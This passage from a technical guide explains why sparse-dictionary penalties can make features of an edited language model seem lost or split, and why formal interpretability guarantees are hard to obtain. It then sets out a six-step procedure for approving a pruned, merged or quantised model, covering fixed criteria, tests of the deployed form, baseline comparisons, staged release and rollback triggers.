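With λ = 0.8, the lowest value for r ≥ 0 is at r = 0, so the feature appears to be gone even though the edit only weakened it.

The same penalty can split a shared feature in two. One feature with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two features that fire on the same tokens, each with one of those directions, incur the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. A concept that survived the edit could therefore show up as one lost feature and one new one. A TopK crosscoder is less prone to this because it limits the number of active features and doesn't penalize length. With either design, the engineer can check an apparent loss with labelled examples of the concept.

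### Formal guarantees

A held-out test supports conclusions about text similar to the test data. A formal guarantee would cover every input of a stated kind, including those nobody thought to test. A language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one. Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, for example, allows more than 10⁵⁴ different ten-token prompts.

An interpretability-based proof would replace most of this checking with an argument about how the model works. Suppose a known circuit favours the right answer by at least a certain margin on every input of some kind. If the rest of the model can never shift the result by as much as that margin, the answer is always right on those inputs. The rest of the model's effect is hard to bound because errors can grow from layer to layer, and a bound that assumes the worst at each step soon becomes too loose to use. Gupte and colleagues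 derived a less ambitious bound, which covers an SAE's reconstruction error rather than the model's answers.

Exact checks are possible for very small circuits. Senthil Kumar tested all 5,952 subsets of the 19 circuits with at most 13 connections. In 11 of the circuits, no smaller subset was good enough. But each additional connection doubles the number of subsets, so a circuit with 400 connections would have 2⁴⁰⁰. The results are also exact only for the 200 examples used in the test and may not hold for other prompts. For a pruned or merged model with billions of weights, the engineer has to rely on statistical tests.

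### An approval procedure

1. **Save the original weights and the exact difference.** Restore the original from the saved files once and confirm that every weight matches. The reason is arithmetic: subtracting an update in a 16-bit format can give the wrong weights.

2. **Fix the criteria before testing.** List the behaviours to protect, the margin for each, the number of questions and the scoring program. Set aside final test questions that nobody will use for choosing or tuning. Statistical theory supports fixing these in advance, and Singh shows why the scoring program belongs on the list: a different rule for extracting answers moved one unchanged model's maths accuracy from 23% to 57%. The size of each margin is a judgement about the product.

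3. **Test a copy in the form that users will get.** Run the original twice to measure background flips, then compare the copy with it on the final questions. Include perplexity on several kinds of text, the number of changed answers and a paired non-inferiority test for each protected behaviour. If the team will keep using the feature dictionary, measure feature survival too. The evidence for testing the final form is good. Kübler and colleagues found a 4-bit Llama model with 70 billion weights that lost 39 points in one serving program and far less in another, apparently because of a software bug. The exact combination of tests is a judgement.

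4. **Compare it with edits of equal size chosen without features.** For pruning, this means Wanda and SparseGPT at the same sparsity. For merging, it means layers chosen by sensitivity and at random. Each alternative should get as much tuning as the candidate. Experiments support this step, since random projections and randomly chosen heads have matched feature-guided choices. It shows whether the features helped, not whether the edit is safe, so an edit can pass step 3 and still give no reason to use a dictionary.

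5. **Release in stages.** The copy can first process recorded requests without showing its answers to anyone, then serve a small share of users, then more. This is engineering judgement, but statistics can help set the length of each stage. If 3,000 representative requests produce no serious failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

6. **Define what triggers a rollback before the first stage starts.** Triggers might include one confirmed leak of a fact that the edit was meant to remove, or a fall in refusals beyond a set margin. One person should have the authority to switch back without further discussion, and the original should be ready to run. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. The original should stay available for as long as anyone uses the edited model or a model trained from it.
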